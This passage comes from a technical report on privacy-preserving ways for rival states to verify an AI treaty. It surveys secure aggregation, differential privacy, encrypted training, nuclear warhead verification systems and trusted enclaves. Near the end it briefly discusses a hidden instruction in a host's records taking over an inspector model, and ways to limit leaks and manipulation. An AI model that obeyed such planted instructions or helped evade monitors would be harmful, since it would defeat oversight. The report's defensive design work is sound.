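A and B first agree on a random number that the coordinator doesn't know, say 40. A adds it to its update and sends 3 + 40 = 43. B subtracts it and sends 5 − 40 = −35. The coordinator can't work out either update from these numbers, but when it adds them, the masks cancel and leave 8. The average update is 4, so the parameter moves from 10 to 14. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so a masked update is equally likely to be any number in the range.

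But A knows that its own update was 3, so it can subtract 3 from 8 and learn that B's update was 5. A can work out the total from the new model without intercepting anything, because a move from 10 to 14 with equal weights means that the updates added up to 8. A and B can both do this for every parameter in every round, so when the only participants are two rivals, masking hides their updates from the coordinator but not from each other.

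Now a third participant, C, joins with an update of 4. Each pair agrees on its own mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts, and the sum is 12. A subtracts its 3 and learns only that B's and C's updates add up to 9. But if C tells A its update, A can subtract that too and get B's 5. Any two of the three can expose the third this way, so each participant has to trust the other two not to share their updates with each other.

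C also needs secret training data of its own. If it trained only on published simulations, A could repeat the training and calculate C's update. C also has to take part in every round. Archibald and colleagues' system lets sites join and leave during training, which is convenient for laboratories, but a single round without C would expose A's and B's updates to each other.

Martindale and colleagues suggest preventing anyone from reading the updates until many data owners have taken part. They mention Google's work on predicting text on Android phones, where a user's update would be one among very many. But an arms agreement may have only a handful of members with relevant data, and some of them will be allies. If everyone else in the sum is an ally of A, their updates do little to hide B's.

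### Noise

B can protect itself without a third party by changing its update slightly at random. Suppose it adds −2 and sends 3 in place of 5. When A subtracts its own update from the sum, it gets 3 and can't tell what B's real update was. The random change also makes the model less accurate, because the parameter now moves to 13 instead of 14.

Differential privacy makes this protection precise, as a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a party releases. Let $M$ be a procedure that includes random noise, such as a training run, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two collections of data that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

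$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the results look nearly the same with or without the record, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and A initially thinks a particular recording is as likely to be in B's data as not. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, nothing B releases can make A more than 52.5% sure that the recording is there. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit is 73%. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 gives almost no protection, because the limit is 99.97%.

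In training, developers usually achieve this in two steps. They first limit the influence of each example, which they call clipping. If an example would change the parameters by a vector $g$ that is longer than a chosen limit $L$, they shrink it to length $L$:

$$g \;\rightarrow\; g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{L}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

With a limit of $L = 1$, for example, a change of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). They then add up the clipped changes and add random noise in proportion to $L$. Since no example can contribute more than $L$, they know how much noise is enough to obscure any one example's contribution. Martindale and colleagues report that this can protect the training data even from somebody who has the finished model's parameters.

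This kind of training suits A and B less well than it suits a hospital, because violations are rare and noise hides rare patterns most. Suppose the noise is ten times the most that one example can contribute. A pattern shared by 10,000 lawful records can then add up to a thousand times the noise, but a pattern that appears in only five recordings of a violation can reach at most half the noise. More rounds of training help the model learn the weaker pattern, but they also let A average B's updates until much of the noise cancels out. The parties therefore have to set $\varepsilon$ for the whole training run, not for each round.

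They also have to decide what counts as one record. A data centre with a reading every five minutes has 288 readings a day. If each reading has a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit for the full day is 28.8, which is far too high to hide whether the site was running. A and B could treat all the readings from a site as a single record, but then they would have few records, and the noise would have to be large in comparison.

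Even that would leave some secrets exposed. As Martindale and colleagues explain, differential privacy aims to keep statistics about a whole dataset accurate while revealing nothing about the individuals in it. This suits medical research, where the general pattern is meant to be published and only each patient's data is secret, but A's most valuable secret may be the general pattern itself. If all of A's large training runs have the same tempo, removing one of them changes little, so the guarantee doesn't stop the inspector from learning that tempo and passing it on to B.

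The two sides may want different levels of protection. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed methods for federated learning when participants want different levels of differential privacy or must follow policies that require them. These methods would make an agreement easier to reach, but the state with more to hide would add more noise, so the inspector would learn less about it.

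### Training on data that nobody can read

Secure aggregation fails between two rivals because they learn a new sum of their updates in every round. They could avoid this by keeping the data, the updates and the model unreadable until training is over.

One way is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. If the computer adds the encrypted forms of 2 and 3, whoever has the key can decrypt the answer as 5. Neural networks consist largely of additions and multiplications, and approximations can replace most of the rest, so a computer could in principle train one without reading the data. But each operation adds random error to the encrypted result, and in a long calculation, removing it requires a procedure that takes a lot of computation. The parties also have to decide who holds the key. In one of Martindale and colleagues' scenarios, several owners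 encrypt their data for the same client, who could decrypt all of it, so they may need a contract that forbids the server to give the client that data. A and B would be unlikely to rely on a contract, but they could split the key so that neither can decrypt anything alone.

The other way is secret sharing, which splits each number into parts that look random. On a clock with 100 hours, B can split 7 into 40 and 67, because 107 wraps round to 7. A's computer holds the 40 and B's computer holds the 67, and A learns nothing from its part. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds the parts it has. Multiplication takes some preparation. The two sides generate random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$, all split in the same way, so that neither side knows them. To multiply the secret numbers $x$ and $y$, they disclose only $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, and then each calculates its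 part of

$$xy = c + db + ea + de.$$

The differences reveal nothing about $x$ and $y$ if the two sides use fresh random numbers every time. Martindale and colleagues write that secret sharing generally needs three parties to be secure, though two-party versions exist. With a two-party version, A and B could train the inspector without disclosing a sum after each round. Each could still study the finished inspector for traces of the other's data, unless they kept the inspector split between them as well.

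All this takes far more computing and communication than ordinary training. According to figures Martindale and colleagues collected in 2020, homomorphic encryption could expand one megabyte of data to more than 16 gigabytes. One early system took 250 seconds to apply a trained network to encrypted images of handwritten digits, although it could process thousands of images in a batch. A later system was ten times faster. Martindale and colleagues describe training on encrypted data as possible but at least another ten times slower.

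Archibald and colleagues report much lower overhead. Their method, which they call homomorphic computing, added 2.8% overhead to training and 226% to using the model. They attribute this to encrypting and decrypting the data. They don't report the traffic between parties that distrust each other, which Martindale and colleagues say is one reason secret-shared training is slow. The 2.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to the overhead A and B would face.

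That traffic grows with the size of the model. Training a simple neural network takes about three multiplications per parameter for each example, so a network with a million parameters that goes through 10,000 examples ten times needs about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> multiplications. If each side sends two 8-byte numbers for every multiplication, it sends about 4.8 terabytes in total. With a billion parameters, that becomes 4.8 petabytes, and a language model repeats the work for every word or part of a word. Better protocols avoid much of this traffic by masking whole tables of numbers at once, but they also have to carry out comparisons, which require more traffic than multiplications. A and B could plausibly train a detector for power readings this way, but they would have to send vastly more data to train a model that reads code.

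The overhead also depends on how badly the parties may behave. Protocols with less overhead assume that everybody follows the instructions and merely tries to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A party that sends false messages could spoil the result or trick the others into revealing data, and protecting against this often adds a lot of overhead. Martindale and colleagues describe a compromise called covert security, which is meant for parties that might cheat but have a reason not to get caught. It guarantees only a high chance of detecting cheating. That may be enough to stop A from spoiling the training, since B could treat it as a breach of the treaty. It gives less protection if A wants to learn the location of a spy, because catching A afterwards doesn't make the location secret again.

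### Proposals for nuclear inspectors

Martindale and colleagues at Oak Ridge studied a problem much like A and B's, in which the IAEA could do more with machine learning if plant operators would share their process models and raw sensor data. The study describes six possible arrangements. Two use homomorphic encryption, one with a single data owner and one with several. Two use secret sharing, one to apply a finished model and one to train a model. The fifth uses federated learning, and the sixth trains the model in an enclave.

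They acknowledge that parties who collude may be able to reconstruct another party's data if the protocol doesn't guard against it, and that attackers may extract information from the finished model no matter how well the training was protected. They single out federated learning as insecure even with differential privacy, because a known attack defeats differential privacy that protects only individual records. They also judge most available software fit only for research.

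The following year, Martindale, Stewart and colleagues (2021) added a conceptual design for such a system in *Enabling Computation on Sensitive Data in International Safeguards with Privacy-Preserving Encryption Techniques*. They observed that the many privacy-preserving methods already proposed for nuclear inspection had been difficult to put into practice because operators consider the necessary data sensitive. Cryptography can help only if operators trust it to protect that data.

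*Garbled Circuits For Enabling Privacy Preserving Safeguards* (Negus, Slaybaugh and Farley, 2020) proposes another technique for checking data that a state wants to keep private. In a garbled circuit, one side encrypts every step of an agreed calculation, and the other works through it without learning what the intermediate values mean. Only the final answer becomes readable. The technique works much better for a short, fixed calculation, such as checking whether two secret totals agree, than for training, which repeats long calculations many thousands of times.

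Inspectors do not seem to have made any of this a priority. In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI. The ideas for action in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* include experiments with synthetic data, but not federated learning or training on encrypted data. No rival states are known to have used either method to train a shared detector. Proposals for sharing between governments concern easier subjects. For example, *Technology Safeguards for the Re-Use of Confidential Data*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses national forest inventories to illustrate how federated learning can leave owners in full control of confidential data.

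### The Euratom model trainer

Nuclear inspectors have begun to train models on real, sensitive data in a simpler way. Euratom's inspectors check that nuclear material in the European Union stays in peaceful use, and between visits they rely on cameras in the plants. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), they are now introducing a tool called the Next Generation Model Trainer to train models that pick out periods when something relevant may have happened. In one comparison, the tool cut the number of events that needed close review over six months from 700 to 11. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but gives no miss rate.

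In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) describe how inspectors train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest, because facilities differ too much for one model to serve them all. Each model combines a large vision network, already trained on other images, with a small yes-or-no classifier. The inspectors train only for their own task and label few images. The software chooses the images whose labels would improve the classifier most, and extends those labels to similar images. An earlier paper on this approach, *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, by Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, gives a reason for limiting the labelling: the footage is too sensitive to send to outside contractors.

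But the footage doesn't stay with the plant operators. Euratom's inspectors review it in Luxembourg and can label it themselves. The Joint Research Centre says only that it trains the models in "a very secure environment" and does not say where it keeps the finished models. In similar work by the IAEA, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* that models process footage as it arrives at the agency's headquarters. In both cases, the host has already agreed to let the inspectorate see its data, and the inspectorate protects the data from everyone else, but A and B have no such inspectorate.

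The Euratom models also have an easier task than A and B's inspector, because they only detect activity, and people decide whether it is lawful. A model can be trained on footage of lawful movements to detect when a container of spent fuel has moved, so it needs no footage of thefts.

### Training only the classifier

A and B could still borrow the design. Each would run the same public, already trained model on its own premises, without encryption, to turn each of its recordings into a list of, say, 1,000 numbers that describe it. The two sides would then use secret sharing to train only a simple classifier, with one weight for each number. Training would take about 2,000 multiplications each time it processes an example. By the same rough count as before, each side would send 3.2 gigabytes for ten passes over 10,000 examples, compared with 4.8 terabytes for the network with a million parameters.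 An ordinary internet connection could carry the 3.2 gigabytes in minutes.

Differential privacy would also do less damage to a detector with fewer parameters. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For the same limit on each example, the noise is about 32 times shorter with a thousand parameters than with a million, so rare violations would be more likely to stand out from it.

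This works only if the public model's 1,000 numbers preserve the difference between a violation and lawful work. Vision models learn from large collections of photographs, and much of what they learn carries over to cameras in a nuclear plant. It isn't clear that a public model of power readings would be as good. If it discards the faint traces that a disguise leaves, training on secret examples can't recover them. A and B could instead use a general language model to describe logs and code, since it can learn from plenty of public software.

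The Euratom tool uses a separate model for each camera. If data centres differ as much as nuclear plants do, the inspector will also need training at each site, and nearly all the examples for A's sites will come from A. B would then rely on an inspector that had learned what is normal from the records of B's rival, which B could not look at to check that they were genuine.

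## The case for using real examples inside a sealed system

A machine that neither side can open could compare A's records with B's own intelligence readings without showing either side the other's material. It would follow an agreed procedure and release only a verdict of "violation" or "no violation", so the examples could be as realistic and as secret as the parties like. It could hold recordings of disguises that A and B have actually tried, whereas a simulator can include only those its designers thought of. It would also keep intermediate results hidden from both sides, whereas in federated learning between two rivals, each can work out the other's update.

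Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked towards such machines for decades, using real weapon parts. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, report that Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, had been checking plutonium cores inside closed containers since 1994 by comparing their radiation with stored measurements. Equipment for a treaty has to hide secret information from its operator, but the equipment at Pantex doesn't, because everyone there is on the same side.

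### Attributes and templates

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the two established ways of checking a warhead the attribute and template approaches. In an attribute check, a device reports whether the object has agreed properties that aren't secret. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, built a portable device of this kind in 1999. It checked whether an object contained more than a declared mass of plutonium and whether the plutonium's isotope mix was consistent with weapons-grade material.

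Attribute checks need no reference warhead, but they let the host know exactly how far it can cheat without being caught. If the threshold is 2 kg of plutonium and the warhead contains 4 kg, the host can remove almost half and still pass. Because the device estimates only a minimum mass, the parties may need to set the threshold considerably below the true mass, as Seager (2007) warns in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*.

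In a template check, the device compares the object with a recorded measurement, or template, of a reference item. This can reveal missing material and distinguish one type of warhead from another, without anyone having to write a definition of a warhead. However, the template is itself secret.

For A and B, a limit on communication between chips works like an attribute in warhead verification, and a recording of an approved job could serve as a template. Like Scher and Thiergart's classifier, the inspector would report anything that didn't match an approved job. A template needs one good example, while training a detector may take hundreds. But AI jobs often vary more than warheads of the same type, which are meant to be alike, so A and B would have to allow much larger differences between a job and its template.

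### A template of 16 numbers

Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) measures the gamma rays that a warhead emits and sorts them by energy into broad groups, 16 in Seager's table. The 2001 paper has 17, perhaps because one group joins two separate energy ranges. The comparison leaves out two groups, one because it is sensitive to small calibration errors and the other because it depends on a uranium isotope whose amount varies in plutonium.

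Let $N_i$ be the count from the inspected object in group $i$, $T_i$ the count in the template, and $\sigma_i$ the size of an ordinary difference between them. In simplified form, the system calculates

$$\chi_r^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(N_i - T_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

over the $n$ groups and accepts the object if the result is below 4.

Most of the expertise goes into choosing $\sigma_i$, which includes both random variation in the counts and real differences between warheads of the same type. The allowance is 1% for the group that contains a uranium-235 signal and 20% for the group that contains an americium signal, which varies in plutonium. Suppose an object differs from the template by 10% in one group and matches in the other 13, ignoring random variation. In the uranium group, the difference is ten times the allowance and adds 100 to the sum, so the result is 100/14, or about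 7, and the object fails. In the americium group, the same difference adds only 0.25.

Whoever sets these allowances has to know how much real warheads vary. A and B would face the same problem with templates of AI jobs, and only the host has measured its own jobs often enough to know how much they vary.

### The information barrier

Someone could learn something about a warhead from even 16 numbers, so TRIS keeps them behind an information barrier. TRIS has two small computers in a welded steel case. The "red" computer receives the secret measurement and compares it with the template. The "black" computer runs the keypad and the display. A steel plate separates them, and light signals pass between them through pinholes.

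While the red computer holds secrets, it can send only whole numbers from an agreed list. The black computer looks up each number and displays its fixed message, such as one saying the template matches. The red computer cannot send a count or a sentence, because the black computer has no message for either. Seager and colleagues designed the system so that no single fault could release secret information.

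The inspecting party also needs protection, because the host could swap the template between inspections. When TRIS records a template, each side supplies a random number, and the red computer combines the numbers into a key for signing the template. Neither side can calculate the key from its own number, and the key disappears when the power goes off. At later inspections, the system checks the signature before using the template.

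### Who supplies the equipment

Both sides have to trust the same device. The host must be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to approve false warheads. Glaser and colleagues call the first requirement certification and the second authentication. Steps that reassure one side can worry the other. The host may suspect a hidden transmitter in a device the inspectors bring, while the inspectors may suspect that a device the host supplies always displays "match."

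Earlier arms treaties let inspectors bring their own radiation detectors. Seager and colleagues conclude that the host must supply equipment that measures warheads, because they consider protecting the host's secrets the more important requirement. TRIS gives the inspectors ways to check the host's equipment. In about ten minutes, a scanner examines the case for holes and reads the random crystal patterns in its welds, which identify the case. The inspectors also enter a number of their choice, and the device combines it with all its software to calculate a code, which must match the code from an identical device with software known to be correct.

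*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* describes two gaps in the original design's checks. The instrument that sorted the gamma rays stood outside the protected case, and a programmable chip inside it held data that the software check didn't cover. Sandia has since redesigned the system twice. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with the red and black sides in separate cases and the circuit boards turned so that inspectors can examine them more easily with radiography.

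*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody had yet managed to authenticate an information barrier. It mentions one case in which the United States approved a barrier for measuring a secret object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to check the equipment. The paper proposes using a 1970s processor, which is simple enough to inspect, and storing the template as holes in a punched card. The host publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the card, called a commitment, so that any later change to the card can be detected. The prototype measured a 4.5 kg plutonium ball 100 times and accepted it every time. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't show how often the device would accept the wrong object.

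### Zero-knowledge comparison

Another approach is to arrange the measurement so that a genuine warhead produces no secret data. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) adapted the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes an array of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. But the host secretly adds counts to each detector before the measurement. If $N_{\text{exp}}$ is the count that a genuine warhead should produce in a detector, the host preloads it with

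$$N_{\text{pre}} = N_{\max} - N_{\text{exp}},$$

where $N_{\max}$ is a total that both sides know. With a total of 1,000, three of the detectors might look like this:

| Position of detector | Preload | Count from genuine warhead | Total | Total if a false warhead blocks fewer neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind dense metal | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| Behind lighter material | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
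| Beside the warhead | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the totals don't form a picture of it. The inspectors can see all the totals, but they knew beforehand that a genuine warhead would produce them. In the last column, the metal lets through 420 neutrons instead of 300, so the inspectors see a total about 120 too high.

Real counts vary at random, and even this variation could reveal information. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about √300, or 17. If the host preloaded exactly 700, the total would also vary by about 17, and inspectors who saw enough totals could infer the 300. The preload must therefore vary at random as well, so that the total varies by about √1,000, or 32, whatever the warhead contributes.

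The method uses the same bubble detectors as Lyu and colleagues' neural network. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, simulates replacing the tungsten in a test object with lead. In that simulation, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep the chance of missing the false object below 1%, with false alarms on 5% of genuine objects. The paper proposes retesting every object that fails.

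### Why the host can't rig the preloads

A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a false warhead. To prevent this, the host must offer two sets of detectors that it says are identical, and the inspectors decide at the last moment which set to use on the reference item and which on the inspected object. If the host has prepared each set for a particular item, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will pair them as it intended. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

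Repetition is more convincing here than in Lyu and colleagues' scheme because the inspectors make each choice independently, whereas the same network could make the same mistake in every round. However, this argument applies only to rigged preloads. A false object that blocks neutrons exactly as a genuine one does will pass no matter how often the test is repeated.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using seven detectors, about 1,200 bubbles in total, and arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. An arrangement that matched the reference produced only random variation. They easily detected a mirror image, an added steel cube and a missing steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine item would produce a deviation that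 large by chance about once in 77 tests, and Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test or using a stricter criterion for changes this small. They tested only one direction and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

They also calculate what happens when the host presents nine false items with one reference item and prepares matching preloads for all ten. The inspectors assign the preloads at random, so the reference gets its own preload one time in ten. Otherwise, at least one item gets the wrong preload. If the test misses that 10% of the time, the host's chance of success in one round is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

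### CONFIDANTE

The preloads must remain hidden from the inspectors, so the host handles them and conducts the measurement. Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories and his colleagues wanted to give inspectors control of the detector, so they developed CONFIDANTE, a method that uses no preload. Sandia's *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* describes how CONFIDANTE compares two objects directly.

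The objects stand on opposite sides of a rotating cylinder that has a pattern of openings and a single detector inside. One half of the pattern is the inverse of the other, so when the cylinder lets through radiation from one part of one object, it blocks radiation from the same part of the other. At one moment the detector might receive 70 neutrons from the left object and 30 from the right, and at the next 40 and 60. If the objects are identical, the total stays at 100 apart from random variation, but if they differ, it rises and falls as the cylinder turns.

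Since a matching pair gives only a steady count, inspectors can watch the measurement in real time and might even run it themselves. The system stores no template that anybody could steal or alter. In a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, it matched two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide and told two different objects apart. But if the objects aren't perfectly aligned, their outlines may appear in the data. To prevent this, Marleau's team suggests immediately reducing the data to a single number that shows whether the count is steady. Inspectors also need a genuine warhead beside the inspected one, because two identical fakes would also give a steady count.

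### Limits of the cryptographic analogy

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia review of the original zero-knowledge proposal, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues conclude that the analogy with cryptography "breaks down quickly". A cryptographic proof gains its strength from repetition, which takes a computer almost no time. But each warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and they doubt that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object. With so few measurements, neither side would easily accept an occasional failure by chance.

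A failed measurement can also expose secrets. The counts cancel only when everything matches, so if the warhead is slightly out of position, its edges appear in the picture. If the neutron source never switches on, the inspectors see the whole preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. Small errors of the same kind in every measurement could add up over many inspections, even if each result looked random.

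This makes it hard to show that the system works. Marleau and colleagues expect inspectors to demand a demonstration in which the system rejects a false object, but this would probably reveal part of the preload. They suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that inspectors see how many detectors differ from the expected total but not where those detectors were. Glaser and colleagues had noted in their simulation paper that their statistical tests would still work after such shuffling.

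Marleau and colleagues nevertheless regard the inspectors' last-minute choice as one of the proposal's most valuable features. The choice doesn't depend on neutrons or bubbles, so A and B could use it with software. The host could supply several sealed computers, and the inspecting party could choose one for the inspection and take another apart.

### Enclaves

Software avoids the problem of costly repetition, since a computer can compare two recordings a million times. The usual place to run it would be an enclave, which Duddu and He used for their prototype. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how an enclave keeps data private and proves what it ran:

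1. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the computer's owner sees only scrambled data.
2. When a program starts, the processor calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A distant user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
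5. If both are correct, the user sends data that only this enclave can decrypt.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to running a language model this way. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) ran models in the protected mode of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and found that the extra delay was negligible for sufficiently large models.

The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the result. Gloria Z reports that a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI system focused particularly on settings that the fingerprint might leave out. If A could use such a setting to change the inspector's threshold, B would receive valid proof that the approved program had run but still get the wrong verdict.

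### A plan that both sides sign

An enclave can prove which program ran, but the parties still have to agree on the program. Shumailov and colleagues describe this kind of advance agreement, and *Auditor in a box* turns it into a plan that both sides sign, covering the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. For A and B, the inputs might be A's power records and B's intelligence readings. The steps would name the exact model, its instructions and any ordinary code, and the output would be "violation" or "no violation". The enclave would run nothing else, and neither side could change the plan without the other's signature.

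A short conventional program at the exit can limit the output to one bit (a single yes or no) per run. The limit holds as long as that program works correctly, even if a hidden instruction in A's records takes control of the model. But repeated questions can still add up to a detailed answer, such as the yield of a nuclear test.

To handle false alarms, the proposal also lets the accused party appeal by submitting a small correction to the data or a second question whose answer would clear that party. The enclave evaluates the appeal under rules both sides have signed. A public log records every failed appeal to stop a cheat from trying corrections until one passes.

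The plan could also make it harder for A to practise against its own copy of the model. It might include several approved models, with the enclave choosing one at random for each inspection, so that a trick would have to work on all of them. Each side could also add a secret filter that checks for attempts to manipulate the model. B would trust its own filter and A couldn't rehearse against it, but each side would have to make sure the other's filter couldn't send out data.

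*Auditor in a box* describes a working prototype that runs complete plans in a commercial enclave. In one example, an AI company may ask only what share of a user's conversations concern work. The system classifies the conversations and releases totals but no text. The paper reports no accuracy figures, and no hostile party has tried to break the system. The public demonstration isn't secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. The prototype is useful for showing that the parts work together, but it gives no estimate of how well they would protect a state's secrets.

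*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same arrangement to AI companies that monitor their customers' conversations for misuse. The customer and the company sign a plan, and the enclave never evaluates a question outside it. A company that checks for requests for help with weapons therefore can't secretly start checking for political opinions. The abstract describes this guarantee but gives no error rates, and the guarantee covers which questions the model answers, not whether its answers are correct.

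*Auditor in a box* also describes a way to keep records between inspections. The host encrypts them with a key that only the approved enclave can use, then stores them. This would help with training runs that last for months, because the enclave could read old records even though the model retains nothing from one inspection to the next.

### When the sealed system trains a model

These systems compare or classify secret data and then release a short answer. Training, by contrast, produces a model whose parameters are meant to preserve whatever was useful in the examples, so a finished model that leaves the enclave contains some information about them. A model with a million 16-bit parameters contains 16 million bits. A simple program at the exit can check that an answer is "yes" or "no", but it can't check that none of those 16 million bits describe A's facilities.

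A and B could keep the finished model in the enclave and release only its verdicts. At 288 checks a day, the verdicts could reveal at most 288 bits a day. An honest inspector with a 1% false-alarm rate and no violations to report would reveal about 23 bits a day, because almost every answer is the expected one. However, neither side could then take the model home and test it privately, as Schneier recommends.

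Training is also harder when developers can't see the examples. They usually study the ones a model gets wrong to find mislabelled data, a broken sensor or a missing kind of example. In a sealed system, they would have to anticipate these problems in the signed plan. If they ask the enclave for more information after each failed attempt, the answers gradually reveal the secret examples.

A template suggests another way, because a network can learn to compare objects without the secret example it will later use. In *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, Turturica and Iancu (2023) trained a neural network on simulated objects with random shapes and materials to decide whether two measurements came from matching objects. The network would need the secret example only at an inspection, when it would compare a measurement of a genuine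 warhead with one of the inspected object. Its parameters wouldn't change during the inspection.

The network can also work on encrypted measurements, so it doesn't need an enclave. The encryption software could handle only a small version, which examined a single point on the object. On 34 simulated pairs based on a published warhead model, this version was right every time without encryption and 93.4% of the time with it, averaged over 16 runs. A larger, unencrypted version that examined the whole object was 93.8% accurate. A host would be unlikely to accept a false accusation in one inspection out of 15, but repeated measurements or a larger encrypted network might reduce the errors.

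A and B could do something similar with a general language model. They would store a few real recordings in encrypted form and give them to the model inside the enclave, along with the records under inspection. The model could use the examples for that one judgement without retaining them. This works only if the model can learn what matters from a few examples, which is more plausible for readable logs and code than for faint traces in a power signal.

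### Whether rivals could trust the same chip

Companies designed enclaves mainly to protect a customer's data from whoever operates the computer. An inspection between states is much harder to secure, because the host may have the chip in its own building for months and an intelligence service to work on it. Gloria Z describes attacks that read signals between the processor and its memory, exploit how processors guess their next instruction, or change the voltage to cause errors that leak keys. She thinks most of these weaknesses can be fixed and that commercial demand for private AI services will help pay for the repairs.

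The manufacturer's keys are harder to deal with. Anyone who obtains one, or persuades the manufacturer to certify a false one, can sign a report for a program that never ran. If a company in A's country makes the chips, A's government could pass off an ordinary computer as a sealed enclave. B would check the signature, find it valid and send its intelligence readings to A. Publishing the chip's design would only partly help, because B must also believe that the factory followed it.

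Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends largely giving up on chips that both rivals trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only its chemical treatment, which is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also points to three decades of nuclear research that failed to produce mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

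In Cankaya's design, at least three separate computers analyze the same data. The host trusts one, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The computers are in a guarded room whose only outside connections are a few controlled optical links. Glass splitters, which both sides can examine under a microscope, send every input to all the computers. A result can leave the room only if all the computers agree on it. Before it leaves, the host's equipment converts the light signal to electricity and back to remove anything hidden in its brightness or timing. The sender then checks that the message hasn't changed before it goes out.

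Each side therefore needs to trust only its own computer. If B's computer tried to send out A's secrets, the others would disagree and block the message. If A's computer tried to hide a violation, it could block the verdict, but the disagreement would start an investigation. A small leak remains, because a computer can reveal one bit by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya suggests limiting how many such faults the parties tolerate. The design is still a working draft, with many components that nobody has tested against a hostile state.

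It also suits verdicts better than training. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, which rarely changes a yes or a no. During training, these small differences can accumulate over millions of steps, so three computers would have to do all their arithmetic in exactly the same way to produce identical models, bit for bit. Cankaya mentions software that achieves this when different Nvidia processors run a language model, but it would be harder with chips from rival countries.

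Location is another difficulty. Cankaya puts the computers inside the host's data centre, so the host's secrets never leave the building. To use its secret readings as examples, B has to bring them into A's building and let A's computer read them. A neutral site under joint guard would suit B better, but then A would have to send its most sensitive records abroad.

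## Whether an inspector trained on invented examples recognises real ones

If an inspector trained on invented examples could recognise real violations, A and B would not have to take their secrets into anyone's building for training. The two nuclear simulation studies do not show whether this works, because both tested their models only on simulated measurements. Researchers in other fields have trained models on synthetic examples and tested them on real ones, with results ranging from poor to very good.

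### What a model learns from a generator

A generator is a program that makes synthetic examples. A model trained on its output learns whatever separates the examples labelled "violation" from the rest, including differences that exist only in the generator. Suppose A and B simulate training and inference with two separate programs, and the inference program rounds its power readings more coarsely. A model could label every simulated record correctly from the rounding alone. It would also pass a test on new records from the same two programs, because they would differ in the same way. Real recordings lack this difference, so the model's answers on them could be little better than guesses.

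Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the clues are usually less obvious than rounding. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) report in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that synthetic images tend to vary less than real ones in their finest details, probably because their textures are more uniform. Similarly, *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that texts written by language models resemble one another more closely than texts written by people do.

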